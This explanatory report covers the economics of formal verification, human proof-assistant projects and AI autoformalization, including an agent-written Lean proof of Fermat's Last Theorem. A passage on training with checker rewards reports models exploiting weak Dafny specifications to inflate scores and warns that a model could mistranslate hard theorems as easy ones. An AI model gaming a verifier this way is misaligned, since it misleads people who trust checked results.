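A firm that cares only about money will verify a program if the expected loss from bugs, counting only the losses that the firm itself bears, is greater than the cost of the proof. In symbols, it verifies when

s × p × T × L > C

Here p is the chance per year of a serious failure that the proof would have prevented, T is the number of years the program is in use, L is the total damage from one failure, s is the firm's share of that damage, and C is the cost of producing the proof and keeping it up to date, minus any savings on testing.

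In this illustrative example, a 10,000-line program will be used for ten years, and proving it correct would cost $300 per line, or $3 million. With ordinary testing, the program has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, which would do $50 million of damage. The expected damage over ten years is 0.02 × 10 × $50 million = $10 million, so the proof is well worth its cost to society as a whole. But software licences usually disclaim most liability. If customers and the public bear 80% of the damage, the firm expects to lose only $2 million, so it will not spend $3 million on a proof.

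The proof pays for itself only if the firm bears at least 30% of the damage. If repairing the proof after each year's changes costs another 10% of the original price, the total cost over ten years doubles from $3 million to $6 million, and the threshold rises to 60%. A chip maker that must replace every faulty chip is well above both thresholds. If proofs and repairs became ten times cheaper, the total would fall to $600,000 and the threshold to 6%, so the firm that bears 20% would verify too.

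*Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) describes the costs of major software failures over 40 years and argues that they justify applying formal verification. These costs may justify research funding or regulation, but they do not show that individual firms made a mistake by not using formal verification, because other people often paid for the failures.

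The value of p also depends on the firm's other options for removing bugs. Wayne points out that cheaper methods remove most bugs first. His example is Cleanroom, a practice built on thorough documentation and code review, which he credits with fewer than one bug per thousand lines and no delay in delivery. Microsoft researchers with some of the best tools of the 2010s took 3.7 person-years to write 5,000 lines of verified code, about four lines a day. A firm that has already removed 99% of its bugs would be putting in this much work to remove the last 1%.

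Formal verification can cost less than the alternatives for firms that must meet a demanding standard anyway, because regulation makes those alternatives expensive. Developing seL4 and proving its functional correctness cost $362 per line. Huang and colleagues compared this with an industry figure of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, by methods that give weaker guarantees. Four of the teams in their survey, including those behind iFACTS and the flight controls of the Eurofighter, reported that verification had reduced their costs.

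### What practitioners said

In surveys, practitioners mostly blame cost, training and tools, but few of those surveyed had decided against formal methods. Woodcock and colleagues gathered data on 54 industrial projects between 2007 and 2008. They called this a "highly biased sample" because they had found the projects through publications, mailing lists and personal contacts. They also reviewed the surveys of the 1990s and concluded that few authors thought anyone had made a convincing business case for formal methods. One of those surveys, of 12 industrial cases, found no generally accepted way to estimate costs. A later review found that some successes had required "heroic" effort because the tools were so immature, and that advocates had oversold the methods.

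In 2020, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol published a survey of 130 experts in formal methods, who most often blamed engineers' lack of training. Respondents to an earlier survey of 31 people in American aerospace also cited education and tools. Training may be a smaller obstacle than these surveys suggest, since the engineers on iFACTS came from varied programming backgrounds and had a week of formal training. However, they learned to write specifications and use a largely automatic prover, whereas everyone on the project that verified EiffelBase2, a library of data structures, obtained a doctorate in computer science.

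The most detailed evidence comes from Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, who interviewed 30 people with experience of proving programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Asked about their successes, their failures and the barriers to wider use, the interviewees raised these difficulties most often:

| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it (of 29) |
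|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Tools are slow | 16 |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Tools have a steep learning curve | 12 |
| The proof itself is hard to do | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as code changes | 12 |
| Costs may exceed benefits | 10 |

Only ten interviewees discussed costs and benefits directly, but most of the other complaints are also about cost, since they concern the hours of scarce experts. Eight described proofs that break after a small, apparently unrelated edit, the same problem that had led de Moura to start Lean. Asked when verification is useful, 22 mentioned how critical the software is, and 11 said that it needs well-defined requirements. Most of the interviewees were academics, and 17 of the 30 develop verification tools themselves, so any bias would probably favor the technology.

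Better automation would not remove all of these difficulties. One interviewee said the bottleneck was getting the intent out of somebody's head and into a formal text, which is close to what the critics said in 1979. But many of the items in the table are about the work of writing and repairing proofs. Eight interviewees hoped AI would help write proofs and specifications, and one thought it could "change the cost-benefit landscape".

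## How did mathematicians come to use proof assistants?

The critics of 1979 trusted mathematicians to find one another's mistakes, but one famous proof was already too long for people to check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using computer programs to work through about a billion cases. Gonthier recalls in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that some mathematicians disliked the proof because it did not explain why the theorem was true, while others pointed out that programs often have bugs and are hard to relate precisely to a theorem. Even the part done by hand had 10,000 cases, and readers found several small errors in it.

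A simpler proof from 1995 settled most of the doubts, but it also relied on computer code. It supposes that some maps need five colours and considers one with the fewest regions. The proof uses a list of 633 configurations, which are clusters of neighbouring regions. One computation shows that none of them can appear in this smallest map, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could then be extended to the whole map. Another shows that at least one of them must appear, which is a contradiction. Testing a single configuration can involve 20 million cases. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that running the programs again is weak evidence, because a second run will repeat any programming mistake.

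### Three large formalizations

In 2000, Gonthier used Rocq to prove that part of the 1995 code met its specification. To check that the specification itself was right, he decided he had to formalize the whole four colour theorem. He finished in 2005, with about 60,000 lines. To cover the millions of cases without writing them out, he wrote a program in Rocq's own language that tests a configuration, proved once that every configuration that passes has the required property, and had Rocq run the program. To confirm that he proved the right theorem, a reader needs to check only about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and 200 that define the real numbers.

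The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) reports that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". The claims the referees checked were essentially correct, but they could not check everything. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams et al., 2015) reports that the proof appeared in full only in 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

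Hales, frustrated by the delay, had announced a project in 2003 to check the proof formally and so bypass the referees. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. The proof they checked had 300 pages of text and three sets of computer calculations, the largest of which takes about 5,000 processor hours to verify.

Hales had rewritten the proof to make it easier to formalize, so Hales and colleagues do not claim that the original, which the referees had been unable to verify, is free of errors. They corrected hundreds of small mistakes and describe a more significant one in the original. No single proof assistant has checked the whole argument. The Munich group used Isabelle to classify the possible counterexamples, while the others worked in HOL Light, another proof assistant. The HOL Light proof assumes the classification,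 whose statement was translated by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

The odd-order theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means that it can be built from commutative groups. Its proof needs no large computer calculation, but it is very long and draws on a lot of earlier algebra. Gonthier, Asperti and thirteen colleagues describe in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* how they spent six years formalizing the proof in Rocq, finishing in 2012. They had to develop libraries of linear algebra, Galois theory and much else, which other people could then use. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the formalization at about 150,000 lines.

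### Lean and Mathlib

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 and, as Hales tells it, persuaded the company to make it open source. Lean's first user was Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University. In 2017, Avigad's student Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl moved the mathematics in Lean's core into a separate library, Mathlib. According to Kevin Buzzard's *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Mathlib then had groups, rings, topological spaces and the rational numbers, but not the real numbers.

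Mathlib grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in its first two years, with 73 contributors. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) attributes this growth to good documentation, a live chat forum and a focus on classical mathematics, the ordinary kind in which mathematicians can freely use proof by contradiction. By October 2026, the library had about 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors.

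Buzzard noticed that each successful project attracted more mathematicians to the forum, and they started further projects. Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019), in *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, used Lean to define a sophisticated kind of object that Peter Scholze had introduced in 2012 and that helped him win a Fields Medal. They did not formalize Scholze's theorems about these spaces, but they showed that Lean could handle a very complicated definition, whereas earlier landmarks had mostly been long proofs about simple objects. The project was partly an advertisement, and they found that working on a fashionable topic made proof assistants more visible to pure mathematicians.

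In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) counted 1.9 million lines in Mathlib, compared with 3.7 million in the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 4.8 million in Isabelle's archive, although about half of the archive's articles concern algorithms. They think Mathlib is well suited to current research because it is a single integrated library.

If three theorems each need the same 10,000 lines of background and 2,000 lines of their own, three teams working separately would write 36,000 lines. If the first team puts its background into a shared library, the other two write only 2,000 lines each, and the total falls to 16,000. This works only if the first team states its lemmas generally enough for others to use and everyone adopts the same definitions. The Kepler team had proved most of its lemmas only in the form it needed, and had to cope with three subtly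 different libraries for lists.

An integrated library takes work to maintain. Somebody has to review every contribution to Mathlib, and a change to a basic definition can break proofs in distant parts of the library. Riccardo Brasca's *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* describes one change that affected 117 files, and raises the concern that 25 maintainers may not be able to keep up as the library grows. Mathlib now has programs that detect common mistakes, so reviewers can spend their time on the mathematics.

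### Dividing a proof into small tasks

A blueprint is a detailed plan of a proof, written for human readers, that links each definition and lemma to its formal counterpart. Hales's team used a book as their blueprint. They made the chapters as independent as possible and broke long proofs into short lemmas, so that people on three continents could work at the same time. Newer software draws a graph of which results depend on which and shows what remains to be done.

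In Lean, the leader of a project can state a lemma, put `sorry` in place of its proof, and use the lemma immediately. With the definition of even numbers from earlier, a two-step project might begin like this:

```
theorem sum_two (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := sorry

theorem sum_three (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b)
    (hc : IsEven c) : IsEven (a + b + c) :=
  sum_two (sum_two ha hb) hc
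```

The second theorem applies the first one twice, which completes its author's work. A volunteer can now prove `sum_two` without knowing what it is for, and others can use the lemma without reading its proof. If the lemma turns out to need an extra assumption, Lean will report an error wherever the new version no longer fits.

This lets strangers contribute even if they have only a few hours. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which gives the rate at which primes become rarer as numbers grow. Software engineers had been proving pieces of it on weekends, and in June 2025 workshop participants finished the rest in five days.

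### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to check one of his theorems. He and Dustin Clausen wanted to replace topological spaces, which mathematicians use to study continuity and shape, with new objects called condensed sets. For this to work for the real numbers, they needed this theorem, which they called the main theorem of liquid vector spaces. The theorem is that certain "Ext groups" are zero. These groups roughly measure the nontrivial ways of combining two spaces into a larger one.

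According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze worked out the proof almost entirely in his head during one week in July 2019 and wrote it down that November. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, he admitted to "some small lingering doubts". He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and the study groups he knew of had all stopped before reaching this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading the argument, so a mistake might never be found. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. His proof of another conjecture had once satisfied some top mathematicians before a fatal mistake turned up. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) adds that he suspected ordinary referees would not check this part of the work closely enough.

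Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher at Freiburg, led the project. In a January 2021 message, *liquid tensor experiment*, he reported on formalizing the target statement with Adam Topaz and Buzzard, and identified two strands that people could work on independently. His slides, *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin, 2022), explain that the team then stated the key results without proofs, adjusted several definitions and lemmas until everything fitted together, and only then distributed the proofs. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, compare this to software engineering, where programmers agree on what a component must do before building it. If a part was still too hard, the team divided it again.

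Commelin posted the pieces on the forum, and people chose those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on Gordan's lemma because it was close to his field. Much of the work was on basic material that Lean still lacked. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update reports that Scott Morrison added the definition of Ext groups to Mathlib, while Brasca and Topaz proved the snake lemma, a standard tool of algebra. Scholze answered questions throughout.

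At the end of May 2021, the team finished the part that had worried Scholze most. Quanta Magazine prematurely announced that Lean had verified his work as "100% correct", but formalizing the main theorem took another year. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) gives the finishing date as 14 July 2022 and names 18 people who worked on the formalization.

*Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof needed only minor corrections. The project also made the proof simpler. The written version used constructions called Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team wrote down the properties that the argument actually needed and found that a simpler construction by Saunders Mac Lane was enough. This required a lemma they had not seen in the literature.

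Scholze said afterwards that he could not keep all the objects of the proof in his "RAM", and that readers probably had the same problem. He called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Commelin's own attempts to understand the proof on paper had "all failed dramatically". He could still lead the project because Lean kept track of the conditions attached to each lemma while he worked on one part at a time. The mathematical ideas still came from people. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that the experiment had drastically changed his impression of proof assistants, and that he now saw "no real obstruction" to formalizing whatever one wanted.

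However, this case was unusually favourable. A famous mathematician had publicly called the theorem perhaps his most important, and he was available to explain it for a year and a half. The project also attracted 18 skilled volunteers, which few authors could do.

### Why most mathematicians stayed with paper

By 2025, people had used Mathlib to formalize several recent breakthroughs, including a proof by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao of a well-known conjecture in combinatorics. Buzzard was leading a long project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but AI would formalize the theorem before the project did. Most mathematicians, however, had never formalized anything.

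The main reason was time. If a work-year is 1,800 hours, the Kepler project took 36,000 hours, or 120 hours for each of the proof's 300 pages. An ordinary page would take less time, since the total also covers the computer calculations and the revision of the proof. But even at a quarter of that rate, 30 hours a page, a 30-page paper would take 900 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Much of the time went on looking for lemmas, because an author usually has to cite each one by its exact name. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his searches.

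In many fields, mathematicians could not begin because the library lacked the definitions they needed. Stating Scholze's liquid theorem requires more than 1,000 definitions. In 2019, Buzzard and colleagues thought just stating Scholze's theorems on perfectoid spaces would be an achievement, and proving them in Lean would take many person-decades. By May 2026, de Moura estimated Mathlib was fewer than 1,000 definitions short of covering modern research. That gap is small for a library with over 100,000 definitions, but each new concept also needs basic lemmas before anyone can use it.

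Formalizing also did little for a career. Commelin worried that he would spend two years on the liquid theorem only to hear, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it". He took on the project after Scholze agreed to say publicly why it mattered. Alex Kontorovich, who designed the prime number theorem blueprint and has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean can help only with the first. Mathematicians who add to the library do the work themselves, but it mostly benefits whoever needs it next. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said she was "investing time now" so that somebody in the future could have an amazing experience.

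## Can AI turn a human proof into one that a computer can check?

In August 2026, AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Buzzard's project on the same theorem has funding until 2029. By 2026, researchers had been working for over a decade on autoformalization, which means using software to turn human proofs into ones a computer can check. The computer scientist Josef Urban, who thinks he probably coined the word in a 2014 talk, guessed then that autoformalization would take 25 years to become usable, but it took about half that.

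### From a paper to a checked file

An AI system breaks the written proof into lemmas, writes each one as a formal statement, and tries proofs until the checker accepts one for each lemma. A small example is Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which AI agents formalized in summer 2026 on Prove2Me, a website where anyone's agents can work on shared projects. Huang proved that if you pick more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbours. For an ordinary cube, √3 is about 1.73, so any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five.

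*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) breaks Huang's proof into three main lemmas about the eigenvalues of a matrix. Eigenvalues are numbers that measure how much the matrix stretches space in certain directions.

1. There is a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each corner, whose entries are 1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 otherwise. Half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n, and the other half are −√n.
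2. If you delete k rows of a symmetric matrix and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)th largest of the original.
3. For the matrix that remains here, the largest eigenvalue is at most the largest number of neighbours that any remaining corner has.

Picking more than half the corners means deleting at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of them. By lemma 2, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest of the original, which is √n by lemma 1. By lemma 3, some picked corner then has at least √n picked neighbours.

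Next, the AI writes the formal statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. With simplified names, the main one is:

```
theorem sensitivity (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n)
    (S : Finset (Fin n → Bool))
    (hS : 2 ^ (n - 1) < S.card) :
    ∃ v ∈ S, n ≤ (neighboursIn S v) ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

A corner is a list of n true-or-false values, `S` is the set of picked corners, and `S.card` is its size. The claim avoids square roots by requiring the square of the number of neighbours to be at least n.

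As in the human projects, the AI can prove this theorem from the lemmas before anyone has proved them, and it can split any lemma that is too hard.

For each lemma, the AI drafts a proof, runs the checker, reads the error messages and tries again. Many errors are trivial. During the Fermat project, Lean rejected a file with the error "Ambiguous term", and the agent worked out that Mathlib uses the name Gamma both for a family of matrix groups and for a function on the complex numbers. Other failures show that a statement is wrong. In the sensitivity project, one agent relied on a lemma that another agent disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof. When no `sorry` placeholders are left, the checker can accept the whole proof.

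The loop doesn't always succeed. John D. Cook, who wrote *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), has tried it by hand, pasting Lean's error messages into a chat with Claude. He needed four rounds for a pair of formulas about rotations and eleven for a theorem in abstract algebra, where the result still had five gaps.

Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, automated the loop for a topology textbook. Whenever the AI's screen had not changed for a minute, a short script sent it a message to reread a file of rules and continue. Urban estimates that the script sent this message 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. The rules were by then in their 14th version, and some were responses to earlier mistakes. Under them, the AI must not search endlessly for easy lemmas or throw away its own work, as it once did with 9,000 lines.

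The AI was stuck longest on the Tietze extension theorem. The textbook's proof uses an infinite sum of functions, but the book doesn't cover some of the theory behind such sums until eight sections later. The AI wrote out the terms one at a time, up to the twelfth, and added about 4,500 lines in almost four hours. Then it dropped this approach and moved the missing theory earlier. About 6,000 of the finished proof's 10,369 lines are useless.

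### Training with the checker's verdict as reward

Language models learned to write formal proofs partly through reinforcement learning, training in which a model makes many attempts and successful ones become more likely. A proof checker can score each attempt, giving 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if not, so nobody has to read the proofs.

In one common version, the model writes several proofs of the same statement, and the training compares each proof's reward with the group's average. Suppose the checker accepts two proofs out of eight, and an accepted proof earns 1 while a rejected one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the accepted proofs are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. The training makes the model more likely to write text like the accepted proofs and less likely to write text like the rest. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average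 and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) calls it the first AI system to reach that level with formally verified proofs. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard in 2025. It combined a search for Lean proofs with a model that reasons in ordinary language and turns its argument into lemmas for the search to prove (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025, *Aristotle*). Both systems solved problems rather than translating known proofs, but the skills overlap because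 a written proof leaves out many steps that a translator has to prove.

Models can game this reward, as Tan found when training them to write verified programs in Dafny. Their verification score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but they had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models respond to Dafny's feedback, the score rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a more credible improvement. Mathematics has the same problem if a model writes its own formal statements and is trained only on the checker's verdict. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the translation is faithful, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to mistranslate a hard theorem as an easy one.

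By 2026, the way developers organised a model's work also mattered a lot. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compared the LeanMarathon system with Aristotle on two papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős. On the first, Aristotle ran for 40 hours and left gaps at the two deepest steps. On the second, it ran for 24 hours and produced a single theorem with no proof. LeanMarathon finished both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, so they may have known better how to get good results from their own system. But an earlier version of LeanMarathon had also stalled on the first paper, with 26 gaps, which suggests that the organisation made a difference.

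### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work. It starts by assuming that xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ has a solution for some prime p, and uses the numbers in that solution to define a cubic equation called the Frey curve. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, showed that curves of this kind are modular, meaning that each one matches a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a modular form of one very simple type must exist. No form of that type exists, so the equation has no solution.

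Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University helped design Prove2Me, wanted to see how far Claude could get in formalizing the proof. In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab, adds that they duplicated one another's work, and attributes the failure to the proof being too large for any single agent to handle. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

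Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, which keeps every theorem statement in a shared graph and links it to the lemmas its proof uses. An agent does not need to remember the project, because it can find an unproved statement in the graph and work on that. Nobody can edit a statement once it is in the graph, so one agent's changes cannot break another's proof. Lean also has less to recompile, because the platform stores statements and proofs in separate files. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing results instead of proving them again.

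A proof on Prove2Me may use lemmas that are still open. When an agent proves the last of these, the platform automatically marks the theorem that uses them as proved, and then any theorem whose proof lacked only that one. The Fermat run ended this way on the evening of 17 August. An agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform had marked Ribet's theorem, the final part of Wiles's argument and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

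Between failure and success, Anthropic changed both the platform and the software that ran the agents, and didn't test the two changes separately. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that only the platform had changed. Chen and colleagues, who include Peng, acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of better models in their own case studies.

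Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run. The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, along with about 533,000 small supporting lemmas. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at 40 tokens per line, the finished proof would account for less than a tenth of these, so most of the output was probably reasoning, messages and failed attempts. The Next Web calculated that six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. This estimate excludes the text the agents read, the earlier failures and the staff. For comparison, Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years.

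The agents were bad at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. They also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma, so the reviews mainly saved the agents the time they would have spent trying to prove it.

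During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng sometimes suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the proof and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another Lean project.

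That other project also filled a gap in the agents' proof. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 4 and for odd prime exponents is enough, since a solution for exponent p × m gives a solution for exponent p. Buzzard pointed out on his blog Xena, in *FLT* (2026), that the agents' version of Wiles's argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. The project's earlier Lean proof covers all "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so no case is missing.

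Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming that the lemmas the proof uses are true, so two theorems could both pass even if each relied on the other. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt everything as a single Lean project, which takes a large server several hours. They then ran comparator, which confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. A separately written kernel also accepted the proof.

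Buzzard compiled the code himself and checked it for cheating. He had an agent list every line that was not part of a definition or proof, then read the roughly 100 lines it found and concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely. He had already been 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was right, and he wrote that the formalization "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was impressed that AI had worked through thousands of pages of literature and that its results were solid enough to support further results. He now expects people to formalize new research as it appears. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last of the 100 theorems on Wiedijk's list to be formalized.

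### How much people helped in other projects

Hales dates the start of practical autoformalization to a series of projects between September 2025 and September 2026. The table lists the main ones, along with an earlier textbook project by the Meta group that later produced ATLAS.

| Project | What AI produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem (September 2025) | A Lean proof, by the company Math Inc. | Gave guidance whenever the AI got stuck |
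| Topology textbook (January 2026) | 130,000 lines in two weeks | Wrote the rules and sometimes chose the next theorem |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (March 2026) | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 | Supplied the paper |
| Combinatorics textbook (March 2026) | 130,000 lines in a week | Built the system that ran the agents |
| ATLAS (May 2026) | Large parts of 26 textbooks | Not reported |
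| Fermat's Last Theorem (August 2026) | 13 million lines in 11 days | Stated the goal and suggested priorities |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with forcing (September 2026) | A Lean proof in 17 hours | Not reported |

Hales counts the earliest of these as only a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to step in. Six months later, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Math Inc. gave its system, Gauss, only the recent research paper on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and Gauss translated it without human guidance. The article gives the length of the formal proof as about 120,000 lines, well below Hales's figures.

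Just before that, Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional case. Maryna Viazovska, who discovered the original proof, had been working on it with Sidharth Hariharan and other colleagues. They had divided the proof into small tasks for volunteers and planned to leave part of it for a student's thesis. Hariharan said they were "to say the least, very surprised". Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. warned at the time that Gauss could not yet work in many areas of mathematics because Lean lacked the basic definitions. The Fermat agents had the same problem six months later and wrote many of the missing definitions themselves.

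Textbook projects no longer depend on a particular proof assistant. Urban used Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how a team that included Urban then formalized all 39 sections of the same textbook in Isabelle in 24 working days. About 83% of the interaction with the AI was automatic. People intervened mostly to correct recurring problems, such as the AI picking the easy goals first.

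Costs are harder to compare. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 agents on the combinatorics textbook and estimate that they spent no more on computing than a team of human experts would have cost. Chen and colleagues put the computing bill at about $100,000. They report that six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines, for $400 in subscriptions. But subscriptions can be far cheaper than paying per token. Urban spent about $100 on his two weeks of topology, while one tool's estimate of the per-token price rose by more than $650 in 50 hours.

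These are also mostly success stories. Anthropic reported its failed attempts at Fermat's theorem, but companies have little reason to announce the papers their systems could not translate, so the list can't show how often autoformalization works.

### Cook's estimate of the time saved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, under a suitable external force, a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and published a Lean proof alongside the 166-page paper. Cook estimated how long people would have taken to write the Lean version. He started from a 2005 rule of thumb by Henk Barendregt and Wiedijk, that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to formalize, and supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long:

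166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

That is about 74 years of full-time work. OpenAI's system took 17 hours, which is almost 8,000 times faster.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and the rule of thumb is older than Lean and its library. The Kepler project took about 120 hours a page, including its computer calculations. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes paper would have taken about 20,000 hours, for a ratio of about 1,200. At 30 hours a page, it would have taken about 5,000 hours, for a ratio of about 300.

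The comparison also sets hours of human labour against elapsed hours. If 1,000 agents worked at once, 17 elapsed hours would be 17,000 agent-hours. Cook describes the result as a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but his figures measure only time, and OpenAI's costs could have fallen by much less. Even so, the most cautious of these estimates is well over two years of full-time work, which no journal could ask of an author, whereas it could reasonably ask for a day of computing.

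Formalization is also more useful here than for Fermat's theorem, because the result was new and few people had read the proof. However, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a critique cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), points out that a checked translation does not guarantee that the written proof is right.

### Faithful statements and readable proofs

Fermat's theorem was an easy case in one respect, because Mathlib already contained a human-written statement of it. The agents' thousands of intermediate statements did not have to match anything in the literature, as long as together they proved that statement, and many do not match. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns readers not to cite any of these as the general theorem.

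A textbook has hundreds of results that readers may want to use separately, so somebody has to compare each formal statement with the original. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had AI translate 430 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. They could largely automate the translation, but checking that each statement matched its exercise was the most laborious part and needed careful human work. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements AI had proved were faithful to the original mathematics. That figure comes from one study and may not apply to the textbook projects, but it means that readers can learn little from a count of checked theorems until somebody has examined the statements.

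The Fermat proof is also almost unreadable. Anthropic published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of one in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, about a quarter of the files needed changes. The proof could probably be shortened, since 300,000 lines of the sphere-packing proof turned out to be unnecessary, but that might not make it clearer. Buzzard is still working on a guide that will let people explore a modern proof of the theorem.

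## Can AI prove that software and chips are correct?

Unreadable proofs are less of a problem for engineers than for mathematicians, because someone who needs a program not to crash doesn't need to know why it won't. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a collection of such proofs in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, which is almost 14 times the length of the Fermat proof.

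### From a random test to a theorem

A fuzz test feeds a program random inputs and reports any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests on open-source software continuously. For each test, somebody has written an entry point, a small function that passes the input to the part of the library under test.

Fuzz tests easily find common bugs but often miss rare ones. If a bug affects a fraction ε of all inputs, then *k* independent random tests will all miss it with probability

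(1 − ε)ᵏ

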